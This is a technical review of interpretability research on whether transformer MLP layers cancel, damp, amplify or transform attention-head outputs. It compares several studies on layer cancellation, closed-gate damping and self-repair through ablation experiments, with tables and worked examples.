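A neuron's weights give the directions it reads and writes, and its bias gives the constant it adds, but whether it fires depends on everything else in the stream. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) reports that in layer 10 of the model it studies, removing the stream's component along its average direction raised the share of neuron activations above 0.5 by 8.5 percentage points. That component is present on nearly every input and had been suppressing the neurons.

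Removing a component also shortens the stream, which could make neurons fire more because of layer normalisation. To rule this out, the study moved the component to a random direction, keeping the stream's length about the same, and the share still rose by 7.8 points. Moving it to another layer's average direction, which had a cosine of 0.94 with the original, left firing almost unchanged. So the neurons' firing depends on that particular direction, and the component along it might be why a depletion neuron with a strongly negative cosine does not fire on most text.

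This also affects how to measure a head's response coefficient. If part of a head's output lies along the shared direction, subtracting the whole output could activate neurons unrelated to the head's message. The version that uses the difference from the head's average output would mostly avoid this.

The weights alone also don't show which head's output a neuron is acting on. For a plain MLP, one could approximate the response to each head's output a_h at a given token by summing (w_in · a_h)(w_out · a_h) over the neurons active there. The vectors w_in and w_out come from the weights, but finding which neurons are active and what the heads have written requires running the model on real text.

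## Measuring cancellation on ordinary text

We can test whether later layers cancel part of what earlier layers add to the residual stream by running a model on ordinary text and recording each layer's addition. The usual measure is the cosine between two layers' additions at the same token. If one layer adds (3, 1) and the next adds (−1, 1), the cosine is about −0.45, which means the second layer has partly undone what the first wrote.

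A negative cosine, averaged over many tokens, shows that layers cancel each other, but not that an MLP selectively cancels particular content. An MLP that shrank everything it read would also produce a negative cosine. Two recent papers reach different conclusions about whether the cancellation is selective.

### Adjacent layers write against each other

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, looked for cancellation in seven families of open models. For each token, they took what each layer adds to the stream (its attention output plus its MLP output) and computed the cosine between the additions of every pair of layers. They averaged these cosines over about 100,000 tokens from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

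They report that adjacent layers in the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 families had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, with some as low as −0.4. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or wrote in similar directions. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models showed no consistent cancellation.

These cosines are much too large to arise by chance in a stream of 4,096 dimensions. To test whether two layers write in opposed directions regardless of the token, Patrawala and colleagues compared one layer's contribution at one token with the next layer's contribution at a different token. The average cosine was −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033, so the opposition depends on both layers working on the same token. The models also learn this opposition during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent pattern 5% of the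 way through pretraining, and cancellation began to appear at about 21%.

Patrawala and colleagues then analyzed attention and MLP outputs separately. Attention outputs tended to agree across layers, whereas MLP outputs opposed those of the next layer's MLP, as well as attention outputs from the same layer and earlier ones. Attention outputs also opposed earlier MLP outputs, but the researchers concluded that MLPs do most of the correction.

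The opposition between an MLP and the attention output in its own layer is the most relevant of these results to the gating hypothesis, because that output is the sum of the layer's heads. The opposition is consistent with the MLP erasing some heads, but also with it weakening all of them equally.

One experiment tested whether the next layer reacts to the previous one by multiplying the previous layer's contribution by factors between 0 and 2 before the next layer read it. The next layer's opposition to the contribution grew almost linearly with the factor. When the contribution was removed completely, the next layer wrote slightly in its direction instead. A common cause earlier in the model would not produce this pattern, so the opposition depends at least partly on the next layer reading the previous layer's contribution.

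Patrawala and colleagues explain the pattern with a "propose-and-reject" hypothesis. In their example, a model processes the token "202" in "1,808,202", and one layer writes "hundred", "thousand" and "million" as possible readings. The next layer uses the context to remove the wrong ones. They say they did not test this hypothesis.

### What the next layer would have written anyway

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, split the cancellation into parts. They took the previous layer's contribution, v, and ran the next layer's MLP with and without v in its input. What the next layer writes along v, as a fraction of v's length, is then

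attention + co-writing − damping

The attention term is what the next layer's heads write along v. Co-writing is what the MLP writes along v even when v is missing from its input. Damping is how much less the MLP writes along v when v is present in its input. Damping is the response coefficient with its sign reversed, calculated for a whole layer's contribution instead of one head's output.

They measured these terms in sixteen models on sixteen web documents, cut to 192 tokens each. Before comparing vectors, they subtracted each layer's average contribution and set five unusually large dimensions to zero, because a vector common to all tokens or a few large values can dominate a cosine. The table gives the averages for seven of the models, over pairs of layers between about one-eighth and five-eighths of the way through the network.

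| Model | Attention | Co-writing | Damping | Net result along v | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.022 | 0.275 | 0.497 | −0.244 | −0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.007 | 0.148 | 0.276 | −0.135 | −0.127 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.006 | 0.135 | 0.177 | −0.036 | −0.035 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.148 | −0.048 | −0.052 |
| Pythia-160m (no gate) | 0.036 | 0.160 | 0.361 | −0.165 | −0.155 |
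| GPT-2 small (no gate) | 0.140 | 0.179 | 0.141 | 0.178 | 0.148 |
| OPT-1.3B (no gate) | 0.109 | 0.117 | −0.025 | 0.251 | 0.212 |

MLPs can damp earlier layers' outputs even when the cosine between layers is positive. In GPT-2 small, the MLPs remove about 14% of the previous layer's contribution, but the cosine is still positive because the attention heads and co-writing add back more than that.

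Phi-3-mini mostly fits the pattern too. Its cosine is +0.083 before the corrections and −0.052 after them. The uncorrected value is positive because the model's layers share a vector that is the same for every token, which masks a weak cancellation.

The split also accounts for the scaling experiment. If damping is proportional to the size of the previous contribution, then multiplying that contribution by k should give a net result of attention + co-writing − k × damping. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this is about +0.14 at k = 0, −0.14 at k = 1 and −0.41 at k = 2. These values fall on a straight line that starts above zero, much like the one Patrawala and colleagues found. Co-writing would produce the positive value at k = 0 without self-repair, which they had suggested as a possible cause.

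### The same MLP and another token's write

Damping shows that an MLP responds to the previous layer's contribution. Testing whether the response is specific to that contribution requires giving the same MLP a different input.

Suppose a document contains the tokens "France" and "river", and the previous layer wrote a different vector at each. At the "France" position, Dam and Gopalakrishnan would shift the MLP's input slightly along the "France" vector and measure how far the output moved in the opposite direction. They would then repeat this at the same position with the "river" vector. The output should move further against the "France" vector if the MLP specifically cancels what the previous layer has just written at that position, but about equally far against both vectors if the MLP shrinks any input.

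This differs from Patrawala and colleagues' different-token comparison, which used two vectors that the model had written at different positions. That tests whether the layers' usual directions happen to be opposed. They did not put one token's vector into another token's MLP input, so their comparison doesn't show how the MLP would have responded to that vector.

The table gives the damping of four kinds of vector in five gated models. A value of 0.25 means the MLP's response to a small shift removes a quarter of that shift.

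| Model | Previous layer's write | Its write at another token | Attention output in the MLP's own layer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.474 | 0.506 | 0.447 | 0.456 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.263 | 0.289 | 0.267 | 0.255 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.181 | 0.205 | 0.187 | 0.184 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.297 | 0.319 | 0.332 | 0.308 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.178 | 0.180 | 0.212 | 0.148 |

In all ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested, the MLP damped the previous layer's actual write at a token 1% to 12% less than a write from another token. A write from another document gave a similar result. In nine of the ten models, the damping of the actual write was also within 9% of the damping of a random direction. Most of the effect therefore doesn't depend on what the previous layer wrote at that token.

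The small difference could be a sign of selection. An MLP that removed irrelevant content should oppose "river" more than "France" at the "France" position, and the results lean that way. But the difference is far too small to explain how a model would keep one head's output and erase another's. The MLPs also usually damp random directions less than real writes from other tokens, so they don't simply oppose foreign content more.

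The attention column is the most relevant to gating. In the paper's table, the MLP damps its own layer's attention output between 0.94 and 1.19 times as much as it damps the previous layer's write. (The text gives 0.84 to 1.06, apparently because the ratio is inverted.) The MLP thus weakens the summed output of its layer's attention heads about as much as it weakens other vectors. Dam and Gopalakrishnan did not repeat the measurement with another token's attention output.

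These averages don't show how much an MLP's effect depends on a vector's direction. In the ten gated models, the MLP shrank between 62% and 78% of the directions examined and amplified the rest. In every model, it removed at least 77% of a vector along the most damped 5% of directions, and amplified a vector by at least 33% along the most amplified 5%. If different heads wrote along different directions, an MLP could strongly damp some heads' outputs and amplify others while still damping a typical vector by about a quarter.

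### How a closed gate subtracts

The damping in gated models comes mainly from the shape of the activation function. Most of these models use SiLU, which is another name for Swish:

SiLU(t) = t / (1 + e^−t)

Unlike ReLU, it dips slightly below zero for negative t before levelling off near zero. Its minimum is at about t = −1.28:

SiLU(−1.28) = −1.28 / (1 + 3.60) ≈ −0.28

Dam and Gopalakrishnan call a gate closed when its reading is zero or below. A gated neuron multiplies its linear reading by SiLU of its gate reading, so a closed gate still lets through a small negative multiple of the linear reading.

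A neuron that reads and writes along the same direction can strengthen or weaken that direction, depending on its gate. For example, suppose the stream has a value of 2 in that direction, ignoring layer normalisation for simplicity. If the gate is open with a reading of 2, SiLU gives 1.76 and the neuron adds 3.52, so the value rises to 5.52. If the gate is closed with a reading of −1.28, the neuron adds −0.56, which removes 28% of the value and leaves 1.44.

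Gerstner and Schütze had described this reversal for individual neurons when they classified neurons by their weights. Dam and Gopalakrishnan added up its effect over a whole MLP. In the layers they studied, between 53% and 91% of neurons were strengthening neurons, and between 62% and 83% of gates were closed at a typical token. They count a neuron as strengthening if its output direction points even slightly along its linear input direction, after accounting for the normalisation weights. Many of these neurons would fall below Gerstner and Schütze's cosine threshold of 0.5.

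As with the frequently active neurons in GPT-2, each closed neuron removes very little of a typical vector, but the effects add up. Suppose the stream has 2,000 dimensions and 4,000 strengthening neurons are closed. Let their weight vectors have length 1, let the cosine between what each one reads and writes be 0.4, and let SiLU give −0.15. A random vector has on average 1/2,000 of its squared length along any one neuron's input direction, so together the neurons remove

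4,000 × 0.15 × 0.4 / 2,000 = 0.12

or 12% of the vector, whichever layer or head wrote it. If the neurons' input directions are spread widely, the MLP turns down nearly everything in the stream by a similar amount. This is damping without selection.

In the ten gated models, closed strengthening neurons produced 71% to 140% of the damping of the previous layer's write. The share can exceed 100% because open strengthening neurons amplify the write by 1% to 7% of its size, offsetting some of the damping.

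An MLP that closed most gates and opened a few could favour the directions used by one head. Suppose the stream is (2, 2), with one strengthening neuron for each coordinate. If both gates have a reading of −1.28, the stream shrinks to (1.44, 1.44) but keeps its direction. If the context raises the first gate's reading to 2, the stream becomes (5.52, 1.44), which points more towards the first coordinate. The average contribution of open neurons is too small to suggest that this happens to most of what a layer writes, but an average over all tokens and neurons could easily fail to show it if it happens only in a few heads on a few prompts.

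### Removing the closed side of the gate

Dam and Gopalakrishnan also tested the mechanism by changing it. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for another 249 million tokens while gradually scaling the negative part of its activation function down to zero. A control version received the same training with the original activation.

In the control, the cosine between adjacent layers stayed negative, at −0.170. Without the negative part, it rose from −0.184 to +0.021, and the damping of the previous write fell from 0.336 to about zero. Three repetitions with the training data in different orders gave nearly the same results. In a single run with Llama-3.2-1B, the cosine rose from −0.222 to +0.148, but ended at −0.181 in the control.

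This is strong evidence that closed gates cause the cancellation in these two models, but it leaves open whether the cancellation is useful. The modified Qwen model's loss was 0.165 nats higher than the control's, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct next tokens was about 15% lower. The gap was still shrinking when training ended. It could come from losing the damping, from losing something else that closed gates do, or from the disruption itself. Co-writing also fell by more than half.

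Developers made two public versions of Llama-2-7B by replacing the SiLU gate with a ReLU gate and continuing training. These versions kept only 11% of the original model's average damping. The developers also changed other parts of the training, so the new gate may not explain the whole drop. But a drop is expected from the mechanism, because a closed ReLU gate multiplies by exactly zero.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained small models from scratch. Without the negative part of SiLU, those with 51 million parameters still had 32% of the normal damping, and this remaining damping came from neurons that write against their input. None of the small models showed cancellation between adjacent layers, with or without the negative part, so they provide evidence about the source of damping but not of cancellation.

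### Correction or damping

Both papers report that adjacent layers cancel in many gated models, that the models learn this during training, and that MLPs produce most of the cancellation by responding to the previous layer's contribution. Their estimates of its strength differ. Using the code that Patrawala and colleagues released, Dam and Gopalakrishnan found an average cosine of −0.123 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over the layers where the effect is concentrated, rather than the published −0.2. The strongest pair of layers averaged −0.212, so the published figure is closer to the value for that pair than to the average across those layers.

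The more important disagreement is about selection. Patrawala and colleagues based their case for selection on the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that approximates the layer's response to any small change in its input. They made the matrix symmetric, which let them split the stream into perpendicular directions, each with a number (an eigenvalue) that describes how the layer responds along it. Eigenvalues are on the same scale as the response coefficient, so −1 means complete cancellation.

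For each of 50 token-layer pairs with clear cancellation, they took the 50 directions that held the largest parts of the previous layer's write. The eigenvalues clustered near −1 and +0.5. If the layer weakened everything equally, they would form one cluster at a moderate negative value, so they concluded that the layer removes some parts of the write and reinforces others.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan repeated the analysis on the same text and model, and also tested a write from another token and a random direction. The table shows how often the fifty largest parts of each vector were strongly removed (an eigenvalue below −0.75) or clearly reinforced (above +0.25), and the layer's overall response to the vector.

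| Vector | Strong removal | Clear reinforcement | Overall response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous layer's write | 37% | 29% | −0.339 |
| Same layer's write at another token | 41% | 16% | −0.350 |
| Random direction | 18% | 8% | −0.306 |

The layer treats another token's write much as it treats the actual previous write, so the two clusters aren't evidence that it corrects the previous layer's mistakes at that token. It removes about a third of all three vectors overall. It removed more of the actual previous write than of the other token's write in only three of eleven gated models.

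The reinforcement column is less clear-cut. The actual write has nearly twice as many of its largest parts in reinforced directions as the other token's write. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan select pairs with clear cancellation, the difference has the same sign in all eleven models, although it is small in some, such as 15% against 13% in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The next layer may therefore reinforce some of what the previous layer wrote at the same token, even if it doesn't selectively reject anything. Fifty directions are a small part of the stream, and the overall responses hardly differ, so this is only a hint of amplification, which the dispute over cancellation has largely ignored.

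Patrawala and colleagues also found it puzzling that cancellation happens mainly between adjacent layers, since if its only purpose were to clear space, it could happen later. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that, relative to the write's size, the MLP two layers on still damps a write 90% to 95% as strongly as the next layer's MLP does. But by then the layer in between has often removed part of the write, and attention heads have added more in the same direction. The cosine therefore moves towards zero or becomes positive, even though the MLP responds to older writes in much the same way.

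Differences between tokens are another argument for correction. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newline token averaged 12.4 adjacent pairs of layers with a cosine below −0.1, compared with 7.6 for "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation also had many. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend more on context and need more correction. But damping also varies between tokens, because different gates close. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that cancellation was stronger at tokens where closed gates damped more, even after they controlled for punctuation, numbers and word frequency. The correlations ranged from −0.07 to −0.49 across models, so in some models closed gates explain little of this variation.

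Damping explains the average cosine better, because it passes a control that selective correction fails. But an MLP could do both, for example by removing a quarter of everything and also erasing "thousand" at "202". Both papers analyse vectors that mix many features, and Dam and Gopalakrishnan acknowledge that they would need a way to separate these features to test whether particular ones are removed. They tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, apart from a limited check of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In that model, adjacent layers reinforce each other and the MLPs barely damp the previous write.

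### What carries over to GPT-2

Lv and colleagues fitted their regression to GPT-2 small, whose MLPs have no gates, so the closed-gate mechanism can't explain their coefficients. When adding a vector to the stream changes a neuron's linear reading, that change is multiplied by the activation function's value in a gated neuron and by the function's slope in an ungated one. GELU's slope is negative only for readings below about −0.75, and it never falls below −0.13, so a GPT-2 neuron with a very negative reading hardly responds.

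GPT-2 small's MLPs still remove about 23% of a random direction on average, but through a different mechanism. Nearly all of this damping comes from active neurons that write against the direction they read. The mostly negative regression coefficients are therefore expected even if the MLPs don't select among heads. A head whose output these layers damped by the average amount would have a response coefficient of about −0.23.

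This average covers the MLPs in layers 3 to 8, the chosen range for a model with 12 layers. The heads that carry the country's name are in layers 9 and 10. If damping in layer 9 were similar, L9H8's positive coefficient, though small, would be well above the baseline. But the regression gives most heads in layer 9 coefficients closer to zero than −0.23, so the baseline damping there may be weaker. Dam and Gopalakrishnan report the comparison with another token's write only for gated models.

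### Measuring one head at a time

Both papers treat the attention output as a single vector, which can hide large differences between heads. Suppose two heads write perpendicular vectors of equal length, and the MLP's response to each is parallel to that head's vector. If the MLP amplifies one by 20% and removes 70% of the other, the coefficient for their sum is (0.2 − 0.7)/2 = −0.25. An MLP that removed 25% of each would give the same coefficient.

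A version for individual heads would compute the response coefficient for each head at each token, using the head's output minus its average. It would then replace that output in the MLP's input with the same head's output from another token, scaled to the same length, and compute the coefficient again. Subtracting the second coefficient from the first removes any damping that applies equally to both outputs. A positive difference would mean that the MLP reinforces the head's real output more, or cancels it less, than the substitute, and a negative difference would mean the opposite.

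Gating also requires the MLP's response to change with the context. To test this, one could take the "France" vector that a head writes in a sentence about capitals and place it in the MLP's input in a sentence about cooking. A coefficient of +0.1 in the first sentence and −0.25 in the second would suggest gating, unless the other heads' coefficients differed by a similar amount.

Such a study would need many tokens for each head, because an MLP's response varies a lot from one direction to another. It should also leave out tokens where the head writes almost nothing. The response coefficient divides by the squared length of the head's output, so a negligible output could otherwise look enormously amplified or erased.

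## Changing a head's output and watching the MLP respond

An MLP's output may oppose a head's output without depending on it. To test for dependence, researchers change attention's output and check whether the MLP's output changes too. Most of these experiments changed the output of whole attention layers, or of all the heads that read certain tokens, rather than that of a single head. They show that MLPs respond to attention's output, but often by adding something new or by lowering one token's score regardless of which head raised it.

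### How the test works

Take "The capital of France is" in GPT-2 small, where L9H8 carries the country's name to the last position. A test of the layer-9 MLP has four steps:

1. Run the model normally and save the residual stream, every head's output and the MLP's output.
2. Run the layer-9 MLP again with L9H8's output changed in its input. Keep the rest of the input and the divisor of the layer normalisation as they were.
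3. Subtract the new MLP output from the old one. The part of the difference that lies along L9H8's output gives the response coefficient, and the unembedding matrix shows which tokens the difference raises or lowers.
4. Run the later layers with the new MLP output but with L9H8's original output still in the stream, and see how the score of "Paris" changes.

Every other component still receives L9H8's original output, so any drop in "Paris" starts with the layer-9 MLP's response, not with a later component that lacks the country's name.

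Step 2 can remove the head's output, rescale it, or replace it with the head's output on another prompt. Rescaling shows whether the MLP removes a fixed share of what the head writes. Suppose a neuron subtracts only what exceeds 3 along the head's direction, and the head writes 4. The neuron subtracts 1, so removing the head gives a coefficient of −0.25. Raising the head's output slightly, from 4 to 4.1, makes the neuron subtract 1.1, which gives a coefficient of −1. Both are correct, but the first averages the response over the head's whole output, while the second measures it only near the normal output. Measuring the response at several strengths between zero and double the normal output would reveal the threshold.

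### When erasure looks like self-repair

Suppose a head adds 2 to a token's logit and the MLP, in response, subtracts 1.5, for a net contribution of 0.5. If we ablate the head, the MLP no longer subtracts 1.5, so the logit falls by 0.5 instead of 2. The model seems to have compensated for three-quarters of the head's lost contribution, but only because the MLP stopped subtracting.

An MLP that acts as a backup gives the same result. It adds nothing while the head works and adds 1.5 when the head is missing:

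| Contribution to the token's logit | Erasure | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Head, normal run | 2 | 2 |
| MLP, normal run | −1.5 | 0 |
| Total, normal run | 0.5 | 2 |
| MLP, head removed | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total, head removed | 0 | 1.5 |
| Effect of removing the head | −0.5 | −0.5 |

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* defines self-repair as the change in the final logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. Here that is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5 in both columns. The response coefficient is also the same in both. If the logit stands for the head's direction, the MLP writes 1.5 less along that direction when the head is present, which gives a coefficient of −0.75. Only the MLP's contribution in the normal run distinguishes the two columns, so a study should report what the MLP writes in each run as well as the difference.

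McGrath and colleagues draw the same distinction with a toy model. Perfect erasure keeps the output at zero whatever the first component does, while perfect self-repair keeps it at the value the first component would have given. In both cases, ablating the first component has no effect on the output. The two cases have opposite implications for the gating hypothesis, because an erased head contributes nothing to the answer while a backed-up head contributes everything.

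### Late MLPs that lower the leading token

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found both patterns in their 32-layer Chinchilla model. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on 15 other prompts. They compared the direct effect of the same layer's MLP, and of each later layer, on the most likely token before and after the replacement.

In their examples, a later attention layer began to raise the token's score more strongly, which fits the backup column. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The late MLPs fit the erasure column, since they lowered the token's score in the normal run and lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted it was removed.

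Later attention contributed more of the compensation after ablations in early layers, while almost all of the response to an ablation at layer 23 came from MLPs erasing less. Compensation was also most predictable at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance in how later layers' direct effects changed. In the middle layers, the two mechanisms together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that directly added 2 would lower the logit by roughly 0.6.

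Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 learned to keep backups because it was trained with dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training. But McGrath and colleagues' model also compensated, even though it was trained without dropout.

These results are good evidence that late MLPs react to attention, but weaker evidence for gating, because each ablation removed all the heads in a layer and the measurements tracked only one token. An MLP that lowers the leading token by a fixed proportion, regardless of why it leads, would produce the same results.

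### Single heads and the normalisation that follows them

In 2024, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* applied the test to single heads on ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, it used a million tokens from The Pile, the model's training data. It replaced each head's output with that head's output on unrelated text, then compared the resulting change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct effect. In several models, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average across the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was largest.

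Results vary a lot around the averages. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the size of the direct effect hardly predicted the effect of ablation on individual tokens, and sometimes the correct token's score rose when the head was ablated. Gating would produce variation between prompts, but so would the random choice of replacement text or changes in other heads, so noisy self-repair isn't evidence of gating by itself.

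Some of the repair involves no reaction from any head or MLP. Let S be the divisor of the final normalisation in the normal run and S′ the divisor after the ablation. If no later component changes its output, the correct token's logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, then the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The apparent repair of 0.29 comes entirely from dividing a slightly shorter vector by a slightly smaller number.

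Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% with replacement text, 99% with the head's average output, and 100% with zeros. For another head, in the last layer, setting the output to zero could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had a positive direct effect. An experimenter who ignored normalisation might conclude that an MLP had been suppressing the correct token.

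The cause is clear in that last case because Pythia uses parallel blocks. Its MLPs don't receive the outputs of heads in their own layer, so only the normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. The parallel blocks also make Pythia unsuitable for testing the hypothesis as Lv and colleagues stated it, because any MLP that responds to a head must be in a later layer.

The paper traces the MLPs' share of self-repair to a sparse set of neurons that erase what earlier components wrote, and erase less after the ablation. These neurons vary from prompt to prompt. Erasure by a few neurons on each prompt would be more targeted than damping by thousands of weakly active ones. But one would also expect the neurons to vary if each lowered the logits of particular tokens, since different prompts have different leading tokens.

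### Heads can do the erasing

Another attention head, rather than an MLP, may erase a head's output. In the four-layer model that Janiak and colleagues studied, six attention heads removed most of what an early head wrote, and they largely stopped when that head's output was missing from their value input.

This experiment also shows why the intervention is useful. Across about 30,000 token positions, the direct effect of the early head had a correlation of only −0.16 with the combined direct effect of the six erasing heads. When Janiak and colleagues isolated the part of the six heads' output that came from reading the early head, the correlation was −0.72. The rest of the six heads' output had hidden most of the relationship. An MLP has thousands of neurons and presumably computes even more that is unrelated to any one head, so its total output could just as easily hide a strong response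 to that head.

GPT-2 small has a similar complication. L10H7 suppresses the country's name one layer after L9H8 has written it. If someone removed L9H8 and the score for "France" fell less than expected, the reason could be that L10H7 had less to suppress. They would have to hold L10H7's output fixed before attributing the smaller drop to the MLPs.

### MLPs that strengthen a suppression signal

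Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied how Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct recall several answers to a question without repeating any. The models listed cities in a country, songs by an artist and films with an actor.

They set the attention weights from the last position to chosen tokens to zero, in every head and every layer. Then they applied the unembedding to each MLP's output with and without this change. If an MLP lowered the logit for "Beijing" more when the last position could attend to the earlier answer "Beijing", they concluded that the MLP used that earlier token to suppress "Beijing".

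In the middle layers, attention mostly brought the subject, such as the country's name, to the last position. MLPs used the subject to promote all the answers, including those already given. In the late layers, attention lowered the scores of the answers already given, and MLPs lowered them further. Yan and Jia describe this as the MLPs amplifying attention's suppression signal.

At the level of tokens, the description fits. Attention and the MLP both push "Beijing" down, and the MLP's push depends on attention to "Beijing". But an MLP could produce this result without copying anything a head wrote. It could read a signal that "Beijing" has already appeared and write a vector that lowers "Beijing", which would be transformation. Telling copying from transformation requires comparing the change in the MLP's output with the head's output vector, because two vectors can both lower "Beijing"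 and otherwise have little in common.

The layer numbers also raise a small doubt. Yan and Jia report that attention's output lowers earlier answers from layer 28, but that the MLPs begin suppressing the first answer around layer 27. They read both numbers from averaged curves, so a one-layer difference may mean nothing. If the difference is real, the MLP suppression in layer 27 must start from a signal that does not yet lower the answer token itself.

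Removing the last position's attention to itself had the opposite effect. In the final layers, this attention raised the scores of all three answers, and without it the MLPs raised those scores more. Yan and Jia suggest that this is a backup mechanism. Their curves for the normal run support this over erasure, because the final MLPs on average promoted the answers even when attention was intact. But the MLPs may damp attention's contribution along the answer directions while promoting the answers for another reason. For example, an MLP could add 3 to an answer's logit regardless of attention and remove 1 in response to it. The MLP would then add a net 2 in the normal run and 3 after the knockout.

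So the late MLPs reinforced attention's push against old answers and offset its push towards all the answers. Gating would require this kind of difference, but the experiment can't link the difference to particular heads, because the knockout affected all of them and a change in layer 20 also alters the input to the heads in layer 28.

More fundamentally, Yan and Jia acknowledge that they could not cleanly distinguish between an MLP recalling an answer from its own weights and one amplifying an answer already in the residual stream. They also used only one prompt template for each model and dataset, and analysed only lists that the model got right.

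### An expected suppressor that mostly promotes

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found, contrary to their expectation, little sign that MLPs in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 suppress the wrong answer. MLPs might be expected to do this if they selected among candidates produced by heads.

Their test used 160 pairs of prompts that asked whether a goal was short-term or long-term. In one pair, the goals were to cook a warm dinner for the family and to become a top chef in the city. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced one layer's attention output at the last position with its value from the other prompt, and measured how much the answer changed.

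Attention in layers 21, 24, 26 and 30 had the largest effects. In these layers, it affected the right answer's log-probability more than four times as much as the wrong answer's. Yet by the end of the model the wrong answer had lost nearly all its probability, so Rios-Sialer and colleagues conjectured that the MLPs caused the drop.

They then replaced the MLP outputs in the same way. The most effective MLP, in layer 27, restored 13% of the difference between the two answers' scores, compared with 31% for attention in layer 24. In layers 27, 28 and 31, the MLPs also promoted the right answer more than they suppressed the wrong one. When "long" was right, the MLPs in layers 27 and 28 even slightly raised the score for "short". Rios-Sialer and colleagues concluded that suppression builds up from many small contributions.

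Part of this pattern may come from measuring log-probabilities. Suppose the model gives "long" 99% and "short" 1%, and a patch shifts the difference between their logits by 1 in favour of "short". The probability of "short" rises from 1% to 2.7%, and that of "long" falls from 99% to 97.3%. In natural logarithms, "short" gains 0.98 while "long" loses only 0.02. These changes are the same whether the patch raised the logit of "short" or lowered the logit of "long". A component that only suppressed the wrong answer could therefore seem to promote the right one.

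This can't explain everything, because other tokens also had some probability. If they had none, the MLPs in layers 27 and 28 could not have raised "short" while favouring "long". Measuring each logit relative to the vocabulary's average would show how much of the apparent promotion is real.

The last MLP, in layer 35, behaved differently. Replacing its output lowered "short" when that was the right answer and raised it when that was wrong. This resembles the drop in the last layer that Lv and colleagues found in smaller models, although Rios-Sialer and colleagues caution that it could be an artefact of normalisation.

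The experiment is only indirect evidence about gating, because swapping an MLP's output shows how that output affects the answer but not which part of the input produced it. The experiment does count against a simple account in which attention promotes candidate answers and a particular MLP suppresses them.

### Transformation instead of scaling

In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) froze the MLPs to see what an attention signal could do without them. They used prompts whose correct continuation depends on the year. For example, "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should continue with "Real Madrid", while the same prompt with 2020 should continue with "Juventus".

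They ran four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on both versions. In each layer, they calculated the year's contribution to the attention output at the last position and took the difference between the two runs. They added these differences to the 2020 run at all layers and measured how far the score moved from "Juventus" to "Real Madrid", where 0 means no movement and 1 means the full difference between the runs.

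The injection moved the score by up to 0.49 when the MLPs could change in response. Niwa and colleagues then repeated it with every MLP at the last position held to its output from the unmodified 2020 run. This time the score moved by at most 0.01 across the four models, and the MLPs' responses accounted for 0.37 to 0.49.

Amplification is a poor explanation for this. If the MLPs only scaled up what attention delivered, the frozen run would show the same preference before amplification. To turn 0.01 into 0.38, the MLPs would together have to add 37 times the signal's own contribution, but on ordinary text, MLPs in such models usually shrink their own layer's attention output. It is much more plausible that attention delivers something like "2010" and the MLPs combine it with the rest of the residual stream to write a preference for "Real Madrid".

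In this route, the MLPs appear to create a preference among answers rather than let one head's answer through. The route still looks selective from outside because the year determines which club the model favours. This route carries less than half of the difference between the runs. In another route, information about the year first moves to the tokens in the player's name, and heads then read the result from there. The movement that depended on the MLPs' responses was larger for sports teams (0.43 to 0.68 of the full difference) than for political and other positions (0.16 to 0.23), so a test on one kind of fact may not generalise to another.

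Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, deleted an attention output after the MLP had processed it. Amplifying a head's output is useful only if later components use it. If the MLP has converted the information into a new form, the original output can be removed.

Gatmiry and colleagues studied 40 trained models that sort lists of numbers, each with two layers and one head per layer. In the 17 models that depended on the second attention layer, they let the first MLP read the first head's output and then subtracted that output from the residual stream. The top prediction stayed the same at least 98.5% of the time in each of the 17, and 99.9% of the time on average.

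A separate test fed the second attention layer only the first MLP's output. In 13 of the 15 models that needed this second layer, sorting accuracy fell by at most 0.05%. So in these models, the first head gathers information, the MLP rewrites it, and the next head reads the result. In the other two models, the second attention layer also used other parts of the stream.

If the MLP amplified the head's output only moderately, the deletion would remove most of what later components receive. For example, if the MLP added 10% of the head's output, they would normally receive 1.1 times that output, but only 0.1 times after the deletion. If the amplification were very strong, the deletion might change little, because they would still receive 10 times the output instead of 11. Measuring how much of the MLP's output lies along the head's output would show whether the MLP amplifies it this strongly.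 In any case, an MLP cannot select among heads in a layer that has only one, so these models show that an MLP can completely transform a head's output, but not what it does with the outputs of twelve heads.

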